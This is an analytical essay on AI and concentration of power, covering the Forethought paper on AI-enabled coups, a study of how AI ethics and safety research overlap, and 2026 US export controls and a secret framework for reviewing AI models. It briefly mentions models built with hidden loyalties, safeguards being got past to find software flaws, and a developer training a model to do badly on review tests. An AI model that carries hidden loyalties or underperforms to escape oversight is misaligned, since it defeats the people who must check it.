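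Safety researchers worry more often about someone using AI to seize power, a danger Shlegeris distinguished from terrorism. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research group Forethought. Anyone who takes over a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many plots fail because these people refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

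The Forethought paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which armies and ministries would then adopt without knowing about it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. The proposed remedies include rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several institutions that can check one another.

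Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, and today's systems could not replace an army. But safeguards against terrorists or misaligned AI would do little to prevent such a coup.

The remedies overlap only partly with what the ethics scholars want. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its influence, but it would not stop a president with loyal AI systems. An audit for secret loyalties would not help a small firm compete with Google. Both groups would benefit if outsiders could see more of what AI companies and governments are doing.

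### How much ethics and safety research overlap

Two groups of researchers shared a fear, but it produced less law than one might hope. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and classed 95.4% of those they could read in full as "disengagement". That figure doesn't measure how much the fields have in common.

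A language model scored each AI ethics or AI safety paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored low on both counted as disengaged. Most papers in any field are about a narrow problem, and a paper about biased loan decisions would count as disengaged if it never discussed AI safety, even if safety researchers needed its method for auditing the software. Of the 163 papers not counted as disengaged, 72 mostly placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but only 1.5% of them did.

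The scores are also less certain than they look. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

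The study separately coded the risks and remedies in each paper, which shows the concerns that the two fields share. Papers in both fields cover opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Working conditions appear much more in the ethics papers, and unfair management by algorithm appears almost only there. Jobs therefore have fewer advocates among the researchers whom governments consult about frontier AI.

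Safety and ethics researchers both worry about concentration of power but often disagree about what to do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that safety papers tend to discuss open models as a way for dangerous people to misuse AI, while ethics papers focus on who controls the technology and who can afford it. This resembles the split Ngo described between people who fear that AI will spread too widely and people who fear that too few will control it. The focus on weapons could plausibly have made laws on concentration of power harder to pass, by making the case for restricted access more urgent and dividing people who might otherwise have been allies, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't test this.

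Earlier failures weaken that explanation. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest internet platforms from favouring their own products. It cleared a Senate committee in January 2022 with votes from both parties, but technology companies lobbied hard against it and the full Senate never voted on it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so fear of AI-assisted weapons can't have stopped the bill, and there is no obvious reason a similar bill about AI companies would have done better.

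Competition authorities deal with companies that grow too strong, but no agency has the job of stopping a president from using AI to stay in office through a coup. An agency that answers to the president would be an odd choice for that job, so it would fall to Congress and the courts. Few legislators have reason to spend time on a danger that sounds remote, and the president's supporters would probably take their concern as an insult.

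### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The charge that security policy concentrates power became much more concrete in summer 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed the order on advanced AI, which called for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

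The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, a US company reportedly prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

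On 26 June Commerce let a group of "trusted partners", including organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. About a week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

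The government's worry was reasonable. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the most advanced models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some basis. If a hostile service could have used them to break into power stations, waiting a few weeks for public comment before acting would have been a poor idea. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

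The legal basis was much weaker. Commerce had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The department could instead have published a control specifying the technical abilities that worried it, so that every developer would know whether the control applied to them.

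A single department could issue the order to Anthropic by letter, and no other department had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

Some critics suspect the administration of retaliation. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the letter was another way to punish the company. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with other explanations. Commerce dropped the controls in less than three weeks once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and the government also held back an OpenAI model, though it had no such dispute with that company. Outsiders can't tell a sound security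 decision from a vindictive one when officials publish neither the order nor the evidence.

### Rules that only some companies have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and leaves out open ones. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) adds that the people briefed on it heard no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used for that decision may be classified.

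Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, sued for the documents in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found. One was the seven-page framework itself. Another 28, nearly all emails, were notices to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government cited a draft executive order as the legal authority for the framework.

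Officials gave several reasons for secrecy. They said disclosure could gravely damage national security, and they cited a 2015 law that protects shared information about cyber threats. They had also compiled the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists the companies supplied. The draft order contained legal advice, which governments generally keep private.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them to escape review. A foreign spy who knew which organisations had early access to a powerful hacking tool would know whom to attack. The testing method may also be too new to publish. A commentator at Semafor argued that the government was not hiding much because it was still working out how to test the models.

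But these reasons don't obviously apply to the basic procedure, such as who makes a decision, how long it takes and whether a company can appeal. A government can publish the rules of a test without publishing the questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) took roughly this position, which accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts. The signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance, free-market organisations such as Americans for Prosperity, and groups worried about catastrophic AI. These groups seldom cite one another's research, but they could agree that secret rules give somebody too much power.

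### Who gains from the secrecy

The signatories feared that a framework shared only with the largest companies would entrench those companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. A start-up that has never seen the rules can't design a model to meet them. The trusted partners come from existing customer lists, so a large company's established clients may get new abilities before those clients' competitors do.

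Nolan reports that excluding open models from review may help companies trying to catch up, but that customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval. The large companies did not clearly benefit either. In June Anthropic lost the use of its best products, and OpenAI had to postpone a full launch. Any advantage large companies gained over smaller rivals came with greater dependence on the goodwill of officials.

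The government's gain in power is easier to see. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, an account of the lawsuit by Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, including limits on what a model may say.

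During the 30-day review, submitted models reportedly have to stay in secure environments where the company's own employees have limited access. That would make it harder for a chief executive to misuse an unreleased model, but for a month officials might have better access to it than almost anyone else. This is close to one of the dangers in the Forethought paper, exclusive access to the strongest systems. The rule could protect against a seizure of power or assist one, depending on who else can watch the officials.

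The wider habit of treating AI as a security problem is much easier to blame than the focus on weapons of mass destruction in particular. Both the June order and the letter to Anthropic were responses to the danger of hacking, and Commerce used an export law from 2018. A model that could hack into power stations would have alarmed the government even if nobody had ever mentioned AI and anthrax. Years of concern about CBRN weapons may have made officials more willing to treat a chatbot as a matter for security agencies, but no document shows how much difference this made.

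Governments can also act on fears about weapons without giving officials secret discretion. The 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues would have put the rules in a public statute. In 2026 Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian body. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided they disclose the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted against Mythos in June, but it would have had to explain why.
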